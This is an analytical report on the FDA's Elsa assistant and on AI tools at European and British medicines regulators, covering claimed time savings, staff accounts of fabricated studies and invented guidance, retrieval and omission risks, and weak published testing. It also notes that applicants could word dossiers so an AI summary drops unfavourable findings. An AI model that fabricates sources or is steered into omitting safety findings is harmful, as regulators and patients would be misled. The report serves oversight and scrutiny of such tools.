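Makary's best-known evidence for Elsa was an anecdote he told in the launch video, that one reviewer had said work which took "two to three days" now took six minutes (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool ‘Elsa’ ahead of schedule*). He had given more detail before the launch, according to Fierce Biotech's *Martin Makary outlines AI plans and the broader vision for his term*. He described AI summarizing a "massive amount of content" and picking out the key points of different articles, and attributed the six-minute figure to the first reviewer in the pilot. That reviewer may have been Liu, whose published remark is similar, but Makary didn't give a name.

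The claim therefore seems to come from one person and to concern summarizing, which is only part of a review. Dinerstein likewise notes in *The Audacity of Hype* that Makary applied the figure to a single aspect of the process. Neither Makary nor the FDA appears to have said whether the figure included checking. It probably didn't, since nobody could check a summary of a massive amount of content in six minutes.

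Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer needs two and a half working days, or 1,200 minutes, to read and summarize 40 articles. Elsa takes 6 minutes, and its summary contains 100 claims. The reviewer needs 3 minutes to look up one claim and 25 minutes to read one article in full.

| What the reviewer checks | Total time | Compared with 1,200 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 minutes | 99.5% less |
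| All 100 claims | 306 minutes | 74.5% less |
| All 40 articles, to find omissions | 1,006 minutes | 16% less |
| Both, one after the other | 1,306 minutes | 9% more |

The saving depends almost entirely on the checking, since each total would rise by only 54 minutes if Elsa needed an hour instead of six minutes. The quicker check, looking up the summary's claims, would not reveal a finding that the summary left out. A sensible reviewer would combine the two checks and finish sooner than the last row implies, but would still save far less than the anecdote suggests. MadeAI's measured saving also fell by half once it included a reviewer's validation.

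One FDA employee told CNN of wasting "a lot of extra time" because Elsa required vigilance, according to Futurism. Others told STAT that the tool struggled with simple tasks and saved them little time, according to BioSpace's *FDA's AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*.

Makary later claimed that Elsa had cut the initial screening of an application from 60 days to two minutes. He also said that 90% of reviewers used it, mostly as a checklist to confirm that an application was complete, according to RAPS's *Makary stresses urgency to approve new treatments quickly*. This check has "nothing to do with the scientific review", according to a transcript published by the FDA. Comparing 60 days with two minutes is misleading because 60 days is the length of the filing period, not the time an employee spends checking for missing parts.

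### What employees reported

The first accounts were mixed. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, quotes a reviewer who uploaded test reports, asked Elsa questions about them and checked the answers. The reviewer found two minor mistakes, but the article doesn't include the total number of answers. Two senior officials got worse results with general questions. Elsa named Robert Califf, the previous commissioner, as the current head of the agency, an unsurprising error for a model whose training data ended in April 2024. Other employees saw it produce false information, according to New York Times reporting cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA employs AI in effort to accelerate drug approvals*.

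On July 23, 2025, CNN published a more critical account, for which it interviewed six current and former FDA officials. Some of them found Elsa helpful for meeting notes and summaries, according to Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. But three employees said it had invented studies or misrepresented real research. Engadget reported that one of them told CNN that "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable".

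Employees also tested Elsa with basic questions, such as how many drugs of a certain class the FDA had approved for children, and got wrong answers stated with confidence. Answering that question correctly requires counting approvals in the agency's records.

Elsa did not have many of the records it needed, so reviewers could not use it to find out, for example, how many times a company had applied for approval. A reviewer quoted in NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* said that the tool had no access to agency files because of concerns about patient privacy, and that the FDA did not want Anthropic's engineers to see them. Yet the launch announcement had promised employees a secure platform "to access internal documents". Employees could upload a test report themselves, but Elsa could not search the agency's submissions for related reports.

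The same reviewer had stopped using Elsa to draft messages to drug companies because it made up FDA guidance documents. One was believable enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for it. This is the most worrying of the staff accounts because a company might run a study to satisfy guidance that doesn't exist. Michael Hinckle, a lawyer who represents companies before the FDA, had similarly warned McKay in June that companies could spend time and money on an issue the software had created.

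None of these accounts describes an omission from a summary, but employees would have been less likely to notice one. As CNN pointed out, someone who asks for a one-paragraph summary of a 20-page paper has to read the paper to learn what is missing.

### How the FDA replied

From the launch, Elsa's screen showed the notice "Elsa can make mistakes. Please verify responses." At a conference later in June, Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, said that when employees worked on documents the system forced citations, so "it can't hallucinate". He then told a reporter that this applied only to answers drawn from document libraries with forced citations, and that otherwise Elsa could hallucinate like any other LLM, according to RAPS's *FDA* (2025).

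Even the narrower claim was too strong, because models also cite real sources that do not support what they write, as Jeong's audit found. Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School told BioSpace that retrieval may reduce hallucinations while making the remaining ones harder to spot.

In July, Walsh told CNN that Elsa, like other LLMs, "could potentially hallucinate", according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. He suggested that employees could reduce the problem by asking more detailed questions. More detail may help when a request is vague, but it wouldn't let Elsa count applications in a database it couldn't open. HHS told NOTUS that LLMs "inherently hallucinate", which was why the FDA had added guardrails, disclaimers and training.

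Makary told CNN that he had not heard those specific concerns and that employees did not have to use Elsa. When CNN asked how the tool could save time if employees had to double-check its work, he replied that they had to determine which information was reliable enough for major decisions, and that the agency did this very well. This did not answer the question about time. Voluntary use also does not fully protect employees who avoid the tool, because a colleague may give them a summary that Elsa wrote.

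Makary also said that most of the agency's scientists were using Elsa for its "organization abilities", such as finding studies and summarizing meetings. This was a much more modest description than the one at the launch. However, finding studies is the kind of task where an invented study does the most harm.

After the article appeared, HHS said that CNN had mischaracterized the agency's information and relied on "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version. Gizmodo asked what was wrong in the article and got no answer. The complaint about former employees doesn't address the main allegation, because current staff reported the invented studies, according to NBC Palm Springs' *FDA's AI Tool for Drug Approval Faces Accuracy Concerns* (2025). Some of them may have used an earlier version, but Elsa had been in use for only seven weeks, and HHS offered no measurements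 showing that the newer version invented less.

### How much the accounts can show

There is good evidence that Elsa sometimes fabricated sources. FDA employees described this to more than one news outlet, the agency's AI chief conceded that it could happen, and it is common in models that answer from memory.

The accounts cannot show how often Elsa fabricated answers, because they are few and anonymous, and the outlets may have spoken to some of the same people. Employees who had a bad experience also have more reason to contact a reporter than those who found the tool useful. Walsh said that about 6,000 employees used Elsa each week. If each of them asked ten questions a week, a number chosen only for illustration, a fabrication rate of 1% would mean 600 fabricated answers a week, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 60. Reports from a handful of employees are consistent with either rate.

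The FDA appears never to have published an error rate for Elsa or an evaluation of the pilot. HHS told NOTUS that the pilot had shown "markedly improved efficiencies" but gave no figures. Elsa has since moved to another company's model, and the FDA has launched version 4.0, so even a good measurement from 2025 would be weak evidence about the present tool.

Lisa Dwyer, a lawyer and former deputy chief of staff at the FDA, told McKay that she hoped and assumed the agency had developed its own tools using the process its draft guidance recommends to applicants. The FDA could have run a simple, useful test by uploading safety data from old applications, asking Elsa to summarize the adverse events, and counting how many of the harms that reviewers had identified at the time appeared in the summaries.

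There is no publicly known case in which an error by Elsa affected an approval decision. In the first months, this may be partly because Elsa had no access to submissions and so could do little review work. The FDA said its experts verify all information before a regulatory decision, and Walsh said work passes through several people before it leaves the agency. These checks probably catch many fabrications, but they offer less protection if each reader assumes someone else has checked the source. Rodman warned that people tend to trust AI systems even when their job is to review the output.

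Lawyers for drug companies told McKay that they might not know whether AI had influenced an FDA decision. If a company challenged a decision in court, the FDA would normally have to produce the record behind it, but according to BioSpace, it might be impossible to tell from that record how an AI had contributed.

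## The FDA's move to AI connected to all its submission data in 2026

Elsa could not search the FDA's own records in 2025. Over the next year the agency added agents, changed the underlying model and began to connect Elsa to the applications the agency holds. Connecting Elsa to the applications should reduce the amount of information it makes up, but reviewers who no longer choose the documents know less about which ones Elsa has used and which it has missed. The FDA appears to have published no evaluation of these changes.

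### Agents, a new model and a shared data platform

On December 1, 2025, the FDA announced that all its employees could choose to use AI agents for work such as pre-market reviews, inspections and post-market surveillance. Employees also had two months to build their own agents for a competition. The agency listed "review validation" among the tasks but did not explain the term. If it means that an agent checks finished reviews, the FDA now uses AI to check reviews as well as to help write them.

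The FDA changed Elsa's model for reasons unrelated to drug review. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* (Chew and Yang, 2026). NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* reports that HHS cut off its employees' direct access to Claude the following Monday. Claude still worked inside Elsa that day, but a banner on an internal FDA website announced that Google's Gemini would become the primary model.

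One FDA employee told NOTUS that nothing could replace Claude for study reviews and regulatory writing, and that the switch would wipe out 18 months of work, including a year of training reviewers to write prompts. This is one anonymous opinion, given before the switch was complete. HHS had not answered a question about the effect on the FDA's work when Fierce Biotech published *HHS bans Claude AI tool*.

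Chew and Yang, who advise companies on FDA regulation and AI, argue that the whole system needed re-engineering and new tests because the consultancy Deloitte had tuned it to Claude. They may overstate the work required, since the software that finds documents is often separate from the model that writes the answer and could keep working with a new one. Prompts written for Claude may well work less well with Gemini, but a newer model could also do better overall. Testing the system before and after the switch would have shown how its performance changed, but Chew and Yang (2026), in *Elsa's AI Model Migration*, found little public information about Deloitte's testing plans or its criteria for validating the new system.

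On May 6, 2026, the FDA launched Elsa 4.0 together with HALO, a platform that joins more than 40 systems for applications and submissions from all the agency's centers. Employees can now build custom agents, generate documents, analyze data, draw charts and turn scanned pages into searchable text. Elsa can also use "refreshed" web data, although the agency says it is not connected to the internet. Elsa has changed models since its launch in 2025 and now runs on Google's cloud. Axios reported at the launch that the FDA had built it on Amazon's.

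In May, the FDA said it had begun integrating Elsa with HALO, and Jeremy Walsh, then its chief AI officer, said Elsa would "soon" become the main way to access the agency's data. The agency has not said how many of the 40 systems Elsa can search. It also seems to have announced no version after 4.0, either as Elsa or under "super intelligence", the term it has used for AI since November 2026.

### From a reviewer's question to a drafted answer

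*Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, by the lawyer Turow, gives the fullest account of how Elsa finds its material. It describes what FDA officials told a food and drug law conference in May 2026. Sridhar Mantha, then the acting chief information officer, said the agency combined retrieval-augmented generation with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to request data from other software. The FDA has not published the full design, but a system with these parts would usually handle a question as follows.

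When a reviewer asks, for example, which animal studies of a drug found dying liver cells, and at what doses, the access controls first check the reviewer's center and role and exclude any records the reviewer may not see. Search software then looks through the rest. It has usually converted each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way and picks the passages with the closest numbers. For data in tables, such as the weights of individual animals, the model can instead query the database through MCP and receive the matching rows.

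The software gives the model all this material along with the question. The model drafts an answer with references, and the reviewer checks the answer and may copy it into a review.

According to Turow, MCP lets the agency keep an audit trail. If the trail records each request and the documents returned, a supervisor could later see which nine reports the answer on liver cells came from. That would make an invented study easy to expose, but the supervisor would still have to open a report to check whether it had been misread.

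The trail is much less useful for catching omissions, since it has no entry for a report that the search never found. Suppose 12 reports describe liver damage and the search has a 95% chance of finding each one. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding all 12 is 54%. The reviewer would see a well-referenced answer whether or not any reports were missed.

Errors can also enter before the search begins. Many older reports are scans, and software that converts them to text can misread a dose of 30 as 80. The reference would then lead to the right page, but the reviewer would notice the mistake only by looking at the scanned image.

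In 2025 a wrong answer stayed in one employee's conversation unless that person passed it on. Athni (2026) warns in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* that a shared platform makes it easier for errors to spread across the review process. If a reviewer copies the incomplete list of liver studies into a memo, and HALO stores the memo, a later search on the same drug could return it. The audit trail for that search would then lead to an official FDA document, which a busy colleague might trust more than a chatbot's draft. The FDA has not said whether Elsa can search the agency's own reviews as well as company submissions.

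Custom agents can also spread one employee's mistake to colleagues who use them. If the employee's instructions for summarizing toxicity studies don't ask for the control group, the agent may leave it out of every summary, much as AutoIND left out the dose-formulation analysis.

### Keeping rival applicants' data apart

The FDA holds confidential data from competing companies. Turow writes that the agency is not allowed to look at one company's application to inform its review of another's. The law firm Hogan Lovells more cautiously describes limits on the agency's authority to use such data to review a later application.

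The safeguard the FDA mentions most often is that Elsa does not train on data from regulated companies. This prevents the model from learning a company's manufacturing method and reproducing part of it in an answer about a competitor. But Elsa can use a file without training on it, because retrieval puts the text into the prompt. In *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, lawyers at Hogan Lovells recall asking whether Elsa would have to "forget" one applicant's data before moving on to the next. In a retrieval system, the answer depends on whether the next search can reach the same files and how long the system keeps old conversations.

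Chew and Yang point out that the ban on training is an agency policy, not a technical barrier, and that the rules for storing prompts and answers may have changed when the provider changed. Part of their evidence is Google's privacy page for its Gemini apps, but the FDA's contract may set stricter terms. The agency has published neither the contract terms nor its retention periods.

Access controls are the second safeguard. Turow describes "tenant-and-persona" tools that control access across centers. In such systems, a tenant is normally a separate section of a shared platform, and a persona is a user's role. Officials have described HALO's data as "compartmentalized and segmented by center", according to Hogan Lovells. Separating data by center could stop a vaccine reviewer from searching the drug center's files. It would not separate the files of two competing diabetes drugs, because the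 drug center reviews both. That would require access limits on individual applications, and the FDA has not said whether HALO has them. Turow adds that employees could accidentally combine files that had stayed separate because the old systems were clumsy.

Strict separation could also make safety problems harder to detect. If two companies' trials of similar drugs each had one Hy's law case, a search across both applications could find both cases, and HALO could make such a search easy. Neither law firm discusses whether the FDA may use a rival's data to recognize a danger rather than to support an approval.

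### What the FDA has published about testing and human checks

At the May conference, officials also described REN Bench, an automated framework that checks language models' outputs against the FDA's own datasets. This could be the most useful of the safeguards. The agency could use it to test Elsa on old applications, and could have run the same questions on Claude and Gemini in the spring. But the FDA seems not to have published the framework's questions, pass mark or results, or named the models tested, so outsiders cannot tell whether it checks for missing findings or only for wrong ones.

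FDA scientists helped create FDARxBench, the published test on drug labels, but it did not include Elsa. Xiong and colleagues found low accuracy on whole labels and substantial gaps in "safe refusal", a model's ability to decline a question when it should.

Officials at the conference did give one accuracy figure, but for a different task. They said AI was 98% accurate at redacting confidential commercial information from documents the FDA releases under the Freedom of Information Act. Turow does not say what they counted or how they measured it. If the figure means that the software finds 98 of every 100 confidential passages, it would miss 20 in a release that contained 1,000.

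For everything else, the FDA relies on its employees. In its May announcement, it said human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". They cannot literally verify every input to a search of 40 systems without doing the search by hand. Reviewers probably read the answer and look up the passages it cites before they use it. The FDA has published no figures on how often they do this or how many answers they correct.

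If HHS classed Elsa as a "high-impact" use of AI, federal policy would also require the department to test it before deployment, assess its impact, monitor its performance, train its users and, where appropriate, give people affected by a decision a human review and a chance to appeal. In its 2025 inventory, HHS put only two of its nearly 450 uses of AI in this class, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*, and neither was at the FDA.

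The high-impact class covers systems whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The FDA could reasonably say that its decisions rest on the reviewer's judgement and that Elsa only helps. That argument is weaker for a tool that selects which evidence the reviewer sees. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the small number of high-impact systems surprised her, since government guidance presumes that AI that significantly affects health and safety is high-impact. The inventory also predates HALO.

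### Counting papers without weighing them

Steven Musser, the FDA's associate commissioner for human food research, said at the conference that one limit of the current tools is that they do not assess the quality of evidence. A tool might report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without accounting for how well designed the studies were. The three could be large, careful experiments, while many of the 100 repeat a result from one small study. Or three good studies could show a harm that 100 weak ones were too small to detect.

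This matters because Musser also said the FDA uses AI in toxicological decisions, to help assess a substance's toxicity from published papers. Current models can criticize a study's design when asked, so the problem may lie partly in how the agency's tools use them. Even so, a reviewer who receives only the count would not know that it leaves out a judgement about quality.

The other limit is that answers can vary from one query to the next. Even a small change in the question can make the search return different passages. If a reviewer asks for studies with liver findings and gets nine, a second query might return eleven, and a reviewer who asks only once would miss that warning. The variation also makes it harder to reconstruct a decision later, unless the FDA keeps the original answer as well as the question.

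### Warning letters about drug advertising

The FDA has said publicly that it does not use AI for enforcement or external communications. But Turow reports that officials at the conference acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters and untitled letters about promotional material. An untitled letter is a milder notice of a violation. Companies must send the FDA their drug advertisements, and software could compare the claims in each one with the approved label.

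The phrase "in connection with" could mean that AI picks out advertisements for a lawyer to read, or that it drafts the letter. A false alarm in picking out advertisements would waste some of an employee's time, while an error in a drafted letter could lead the agency to wrongly accuse a company. Tiffany Branch, who directs the FDA office for management and enterprise services, said that AI brings its own biases to this work, as human reviewers do, and that a human in charge can reduce some of them.

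The FDA told Purolea that an authorized person must clear anything an AI agent produces for the company's manufacturing documents. The agency has not published an equivalent rule for its own letters.

### Whether applicants can find out and object

No rule seems to require the FDA to tell an applicant when AI has helped review its dossier. Chew and Yang advise companies to ask in writing which model the agency is using and to request notice if that changes during the review. They do not report whether any company has received an answer.

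Wagner writes in *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes* that an applicant that does find out could raise the matter after an unfavorable decision, through an appeal, a request for supervisory review or a formal dispute. (The title stretches Makary's anecdote about summarizing to cover a whole submission.) Chew and Yang suggest another argument, based on the switch between models in spring 2026. If Elsa analyzed one part of an application with Claude and another with Gemini, the record might contain conflicting analyses, and a company could challenge the decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. That argument would be strongest if the final decision repeated the conflict, and weaker if a reviewer had noticed and resolved it. No such challenge appears to be public.

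A company could often contest an error by the AI without knowing that the FDA had used one. If the FDA rejects a dose because Elsa misread a toxicity study, the company can point to the correct figure in its own report. Omissions are harder to contest, such as when the search misses a favorable study and the reviewer never sees it.

Appeals are also one-sided, because a company has good reason to contest an error that counts against its drug but little reason to look for one that helps it. If Elsa leaves out the two liver cases and the FDA approves the drug, the company has no unfavorable decision to appeal, and patients and their doctors don't know the cases existed, so the agency's own checks have to catch the omission.

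Law firms are advising applicants to write with the FDA's AI in mind. Hogan Lovells and Wagner both recommend consistent terms, clear cross-references and conclusions that trace to the underlying tables, and Turow suggests running a dossier through AI before filing it. Most of this advice would also help human readers. But a company that tests its dossier this way learns which findings an AI summary will mention, and could adjust the wording until the summary omits an unfavorable one.

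### Who uses Elsa and who is left to check it

Officials have given several figures for how many FDA employees use AI. In December 2025 the FDA reported, from internal data, that more than 70% of its staff used Elsa. In April 2026 Health Secretary Kennedy told a House committee that more than 90% of FDA reviewers used AI tools to speed up drug approvals. A month later, Nextgov's *FDA launches updated AI and consolidated data platform* reported that over 80% of employees used generative AI, up from 1% in early 2025.

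These figures can all be true, because they cover different groups, tools and dates. Reviewers may use AI more than other employees do, and "AI tools" could include products other than Elsa. None of them measures how much people rely on the output. Someone who once used Elsa to tidy meeting notes may count the same as someone who uses it every day to summarize adverse events. Kennedy's figure also resembles Makary's earlier claim about reviewers, which mostly concerned checking whether applications were complete.

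The FDA has lost staff who could check AI output while expanding its use of AI. HHS dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began to rehire some of them in May, according to Athni, who sees an ongoing risk that the agency will have too few people to verify Elsa's output. Others retired early. The FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to Bilodeau (2026), *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*. Nathan Downing, a lawyer quoted in the article, did not expect the shortages to end soon. The agency plans to hire as many as 3,000 new scientists, according to Nextgov. But some employees feared in October that a new performance assessment was a prelude to more layoffs, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

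These totals do not show how many of the missing people would have reviewed dossiers. AI could also ease the shortage. Officials said at the conference that employees used to spend about half their time gathering information for reviews, and a reviewer who gets some of that time back could spend it reading study reports. That depends on whether managers leave the time for checking or fill it with more applications. Reviewers who read fewer original reports may also gradually lose the skill to notice errors in a summary.

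The leaders behind the system, Makary, Walsh and Mantha, have also left. In July 2026 Fakhouri, the former FDA official, said it was unclear who led and governed AI across the agency, according to Bilodeau. The FDA has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*. Trump nominated Heidi Overton as commissioner in August, but Overton was still waiting for confirmation in mid-November.

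## AI tools at the European and British medicines regulators

The FDA gave its reviewers one general assistant, Elsa, and began connecting it to all the agency's submission data. European regulators have mostly built separate tools for narrower tasks, such as finding an old decision or checking a factory's certificate. Narrow tools are easier to test. EMA has published an accuracy figure for one of its tools, but the FDA appears never to have published one for Elsa.

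### Searching past decisions with Scientific Explorer

A company planning a trial can ask EMA for scientific advice, for instance on its statistical methods, and EMA replies by letter. An assessor handling a new request wants to know what the agency told earlier companies in a similar position. Scientific Explorer, a search engine that EMA launched in March 2024, helps assessors find the earlier letters. It now also covers the public assessment reports on newly authorized medicines.

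Before anyone searches, the LLM answers a fixed set of questions about each document, using only that document's text, according to EMA's *Scientific Explorer* (2026). A question might be what kind of trial design the letter discusses. The assessor then searches these answers along with the full text, and opens the letters that look relevant. EMA doesn't use the AI to write anything that assessors consider in the procedure itself. If an answer is wrong, the assessor will probably notice on opening the letter.

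To test the extractions, staff from EMA and national agencies extracted the same information by hand from a set of documents and compared the results. The model's F1 scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision, the share of extracted items that are correct, with recall, the share of items in the documents that the model found. It is calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

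That is a good result for a search aid, but EMA has not published precision and recall separately, so the number of omissions is unknown. If the two were equal, a score of 0.89 would mean that the model missed 11% of the items. If everything it extracted was correct, it would have missed 20%. Searching the full text can recover some of the missed items.

EMA also reworded the questions where necessary to raise the scores. The agency doesn't say how many documents it used, or whether it tested the final wording on new ones. If it used the same documents throughout, the scores probably somewhat overstate the model's performance on new letters. The scores also measure only extraction, not whether an assessor's search finds every relevant letter.

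### REGULUS and the Swedish toolbox

The Swedish Medical Products Agency shares a set of AI tools with other regulators, and 24 agencies use it, according to *AI@MPA toolbox*, a presentation by Doyle, one of the agency's data scientists. The set includes M-RECON, which finds guidelines relevant to a dossier by matching passages with similar meanings. It also includes SCHEMA, which finds known drugs with molecules similar to a new one and can give an assessor an early idea of the harms to look for.

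REGULUS, a text-generating tool that the Swedish agency added in 2025, has three assistants. The first is an open chatbot for general questions and simple drafts. The second summarizes, translates or compares documents that the user uploads. The third answers questions by retrieving text from a collection of European and American rules on medicines and medical devices. The agency runs the models on its own systems, and the toolbox deletes uploaded information immediately, so REGULUS relies less than Elsa does on an outside supplier to handle confidential files.

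The document assistant can take about 75,000 words at once. The study reports in Takeda's first application averaged about 310 pages, or 93,000 words at 300 words a page. An assessor would have to split such a report, which could leave the convulsions reported in one part and the doses that caused them in another.

Doyle warns that the regulatory assistant is good at finding information in a particular document but "not good for horizontal comparisons" across many documents. The presentation also advises users to treat an LLM as a junior colleague, to choose tasks where "90% right" is a good start, and to avoid tasks with a 10% risk of catastrophic failure. By that test, translating an email is a suitable task, but summarizing adverse events is suitable only if someone also reads the source, because the 10% the LLM misses could include the two liver cases from the invented trial.

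The 90% figure is a rule of thumb for choosing tasks, and the Swedish agency doesn't seem to have published a measured accuracy for REGULUS. The agency's head of AI, Gabriel Westman, says in *AI in clinical trials* that LLMs are easy to overestimate and that users should beware of "imitation of work", or output that looks like finished work without its value.

### Shared prompts from 61 use cases

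European agencies had 27 AI tools in use in 2024, 14 of them from national agencies, according to Becaris Publishing. The group that steers data and AI work for EMA and the national agencies has since adopted a common catalogue of tools. It also collected 61 existing or possible uses of AI at workshops in 2025, according to EMA's AI Observatory report. These uses fall into drafting and summarizing, validation and quality assurance, finding information, and a mixed group of others.

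For the first two groups, the agencies plan a collection of validated prompts that any agency can reuse. They have also agreed to pilot a "Prompt Community" in which staff get better at writing prompts. For finding information, they plan AI assistants that search different sources.

A tested prompt has advantages over one that an assessor types in a hurry. It can always include a request for the items that AutoIND left out, such as the control group's results and the dose-formulation analysis. If someone finds a gap in the prompt, one correction fixes it for every agency.

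A test of a prompt covers only the documents and model used in it. If a team tries a prompt on 50 study reports and finds no serious omissions in the summaries, the true rate of such omissions could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If none of the 50 reports contained a rare harm, the test would not show whether the prompt preserves one. The result may also not apply to another model. Scientific Explorer uses an OpenAI model and REGULUS uses open-weight ones, so agencies would have to test a shared prompt on each model, and again after every update.

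Sharing prompts also makes it more likely that several people will miss the same thing. EMA's medicines committee normally appoints lead assessors from two countries for a new drug, and one team may notice what the other overlooked. If both teams summarize the toxicity studies with the same prompt and model, they could both overlook the same finding. EMA has not published the prompts or explained how it will validate them.

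The agencies have little research to guide them. In its survey of EU-funded projects, EMA acknowledges gaps in research on AI tools for regulatory assessment, including how to validate models, evaluate their explanations, audit them and decide when they are good enough for regulatory use. It also lists testing and continuous monitoring among the areas needing more investment. The agencies may still have tested their own tools despite these gaps. *EMA researchers share regulatory research priorities for AI across the lifecycle* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the accuracy and reliability of AI tools were the top research priority in a survey of 273 regulators, company staff, patients and others by EMA researchers and their collaborators.

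### The 2024 principles for agency staff

EMA and the heads of the national agencies issued rules of conduct for their own staff in August 2024, well before EMA and the FDA published principles for drug developers. EMA's *Guiding principles on the use of large language models in regulatory science* (2024) asks staff to be careful about what data they enter, cross-check the output, keep learning about the tools and know whom to consult if something goes wrong. According to EMA's announcement, carried by IEU Monitoring (2024), agencies should decide who governs the use of LLMs, specify what they may be used for, train staff and monitor the risks.

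EMA called the principles a living document that it would update regularly, but it appears not to have updated them. The May 2026 Observatory report doesn't list a new version, and neither does the change log on EMA's *Artificial intelligence* page. The log starts in March 2026 and leaves out changes to linked documents, so it might not show a revision.

### The MHRA's two tools for clinical trials

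The British agency, the MHRA, built two AI tools for the assessors who decide whether a clinical trial may begin. Its staff and their contractor, Informed Solutions, describe the work in a 2025 article in the Biopharmaceutical Report. They quickly ruled out fully generative approaches because, in their judgement, even the most advanced LLMs of 2024 "cannot be relied on to generate accurate information consistently".

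The first tool, the Knowledge Hub, searches past objections. When MHRA assessors find a problem in an application, they send the company "grounds for non-acceptance", which it must resolve before the trial can start. More than half of applications need further information before approval, according to MHRA's *Common issues identified during clinical trial applications*. The agency holds over 110,000 past objections, and assessors want to treat similar cases consistently. They can now describe a problem in ordinary words and find the objections closest to it in meaning.

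While building the tool, the team grouped all the objections by topic and compared them with the MHRA's published list of common mistakes. The list was mostly right but left out several frequent problems, which the agency planned to add. Companies can use the list to avoid objections.

The second tool, the GMP Compliance Checker, checks factories' approvals. A company must show that each site making the trial drug or the placebo is approved for the work it does there. Models trained on examples extract the sites and activities from the company's documents, and an LLM is used if they fail. A matching program then compares the results with official certificates. An assessor sees the outcome with a confidence score and makes the decision.

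The article gives three different measures of the time saved: a cut from as much as two hours to less than 60 seconds, a cut from 120–180 minutes to under 5, and a reduction of "up to 60-fold", although the first implies at least 120-fold. Perhaps only the longer times include a person's review. More importantly, the article gives no error rate for either tool, so readers cannot tell how often the checker passes a factory that lacks the right certificate.

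Companies' own use of AI has created extra work for the MHRA. In June 2026, MHRA inspectors reported that one company had answered a serious inspection finding with an AI-generated response that cited nonexistent references. Staff from several disciplines had to review it and search all the guidance the agency had issued, which took more than 20 hours instead of about four. If the GMP checker saves two hours per application, it takes about eight applications to make up for the roughly 16 extra hours. The MHRA now invites but doesn't require companies to disclose AI use in such responses, and says inspectors will view disclosure favourably.

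### The fall from 91 days to 41

In October 2025 the MHRA announced that the average time to approve a clinical trial had fallen from 91 days to 41. The title of its press release, *UK clinical trial approval times twice as fast with AI and reforms*, listed AI first. Computer Weekly went further and reported that assessors had more than halved the time by using AI, but the dates do not support that claim.

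| Date | Event | Average approval time |
|---|---|---|
| Before combined review | Separate decisions by the MHRA and an ethics committee | 91 days |
| From 2018 | Pilot of combined review, 100 applications | 54 days |
| August 2023 | Risk-based reforms begin; new dashboard tracks deadlines | not given |
| September 2023 to August 2024 | Period covered by the published study | not given |
| October 2023 | 14-day route opens for the lowest-risk trials | not given |
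| Late 2024 | MHRA completes the proof of concept for its AI tools | not given |
| June 2025 | Latest figure in the announcement | 41 days |

The averages come from *The Evolution of Digital Transformation to Support the UK Clinical Trials Regulation*, by Lee, Lam and colleagues at the MHRA and the Health Research Authority, which oversees ethics committees in England. Combined review, in which the MHRA and the ethics committee examine an application at the same time, accounted for 37 of the 50 days saved in the pilot, years before the AI tools existed. The comparison is rough because the 100 pilot applications may not have been typical and the MHRA built up a serious backlog in 2023 that it then had to clear.

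The later reforms did not need AI either. According to MHRA's *New streamlined notification scheme for lowest-risk clinical trials*, the 14-day route applies to late-stage trials of medicines without known safety issues, and the agency expected about 20% of initial applications to qualify.

The MHRA said that "new research confirms" the fall. The study it cites, by Manfrin and colleagues in the *British Journal of Clinical Pharmacology*, analyzed 4,617 applications that the agency assessed between September 2023 and August 2024, and found that it had completed 99% of initial applications within the legal limit of 30 days. This is good evidence that the agency was meeting its deadlines after the reforms, but it doesn't show the effect of the two AI tools, which were unfinished during that period. The study period also ends ten months before the 41-day figure. Digital Health's *AI is helping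 to speed clinical trial approval times, says MHRA* placed the whole fall within the study's twelve months, which conflicts with Lee and colleagues' history.

AI could have contributed to the last few days of the reduction. The tools were in live use by the time the Biopharmaceutical Report article appeared in summer 2025, but the article doesn't give the start date. In October the MHRA still described AI as "now being introduced". The early estimate of savings was up to 180 working days of staff time a year, which is less than an hour and a half for each of about 1,000 initial applications, assuming a 7.5-hour day. That saving might shorten a queue a little, but it can't explain a fall of 50 days.

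The announcement also describes AI "scanning thousands of pages of data to flag potential issues". Neither of the two tools in the article does this. The team considered predicting objections automatically but decided this was beyond the project's scope.

### Errors that assessors can and cannot see

These tools can all miss something, but the assessor's chance of noticing depends on the task.

| Tool | Error the assessor will probably see | Error that can stay hidden | How to find the hidden error |
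|---|---|---|---|
| Search (Scientific Explorer, Knowledge Hub) | An irrelevant document | A relevant decision missing from the results | Search again in other words, or by hand |
| Checking (GMP Compliance Checker) | A warning about a properly certified factory | A pass for a factory without the right certificate | Recheck passes by hand |
| Drafting (REGULUS) | Awkward or repetitive text | A changed number or a missing harm | Read the source document |

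When a search misses a relevant result, the harm is usually limited, because the assessor still has to read the new application and form a view of it. The likely harm is an inconsistent decision. But the Knowledge Hub can only return objections that someone has raised before, so an assessor who uses it as a checklist might overlook a new kind of danger.

A false pass from the checking tool is more serious. An assessor has little reason to recheck the documents after a confident pass, so people in the trial could receive a drug from a factory that no inspector has approved for that work.

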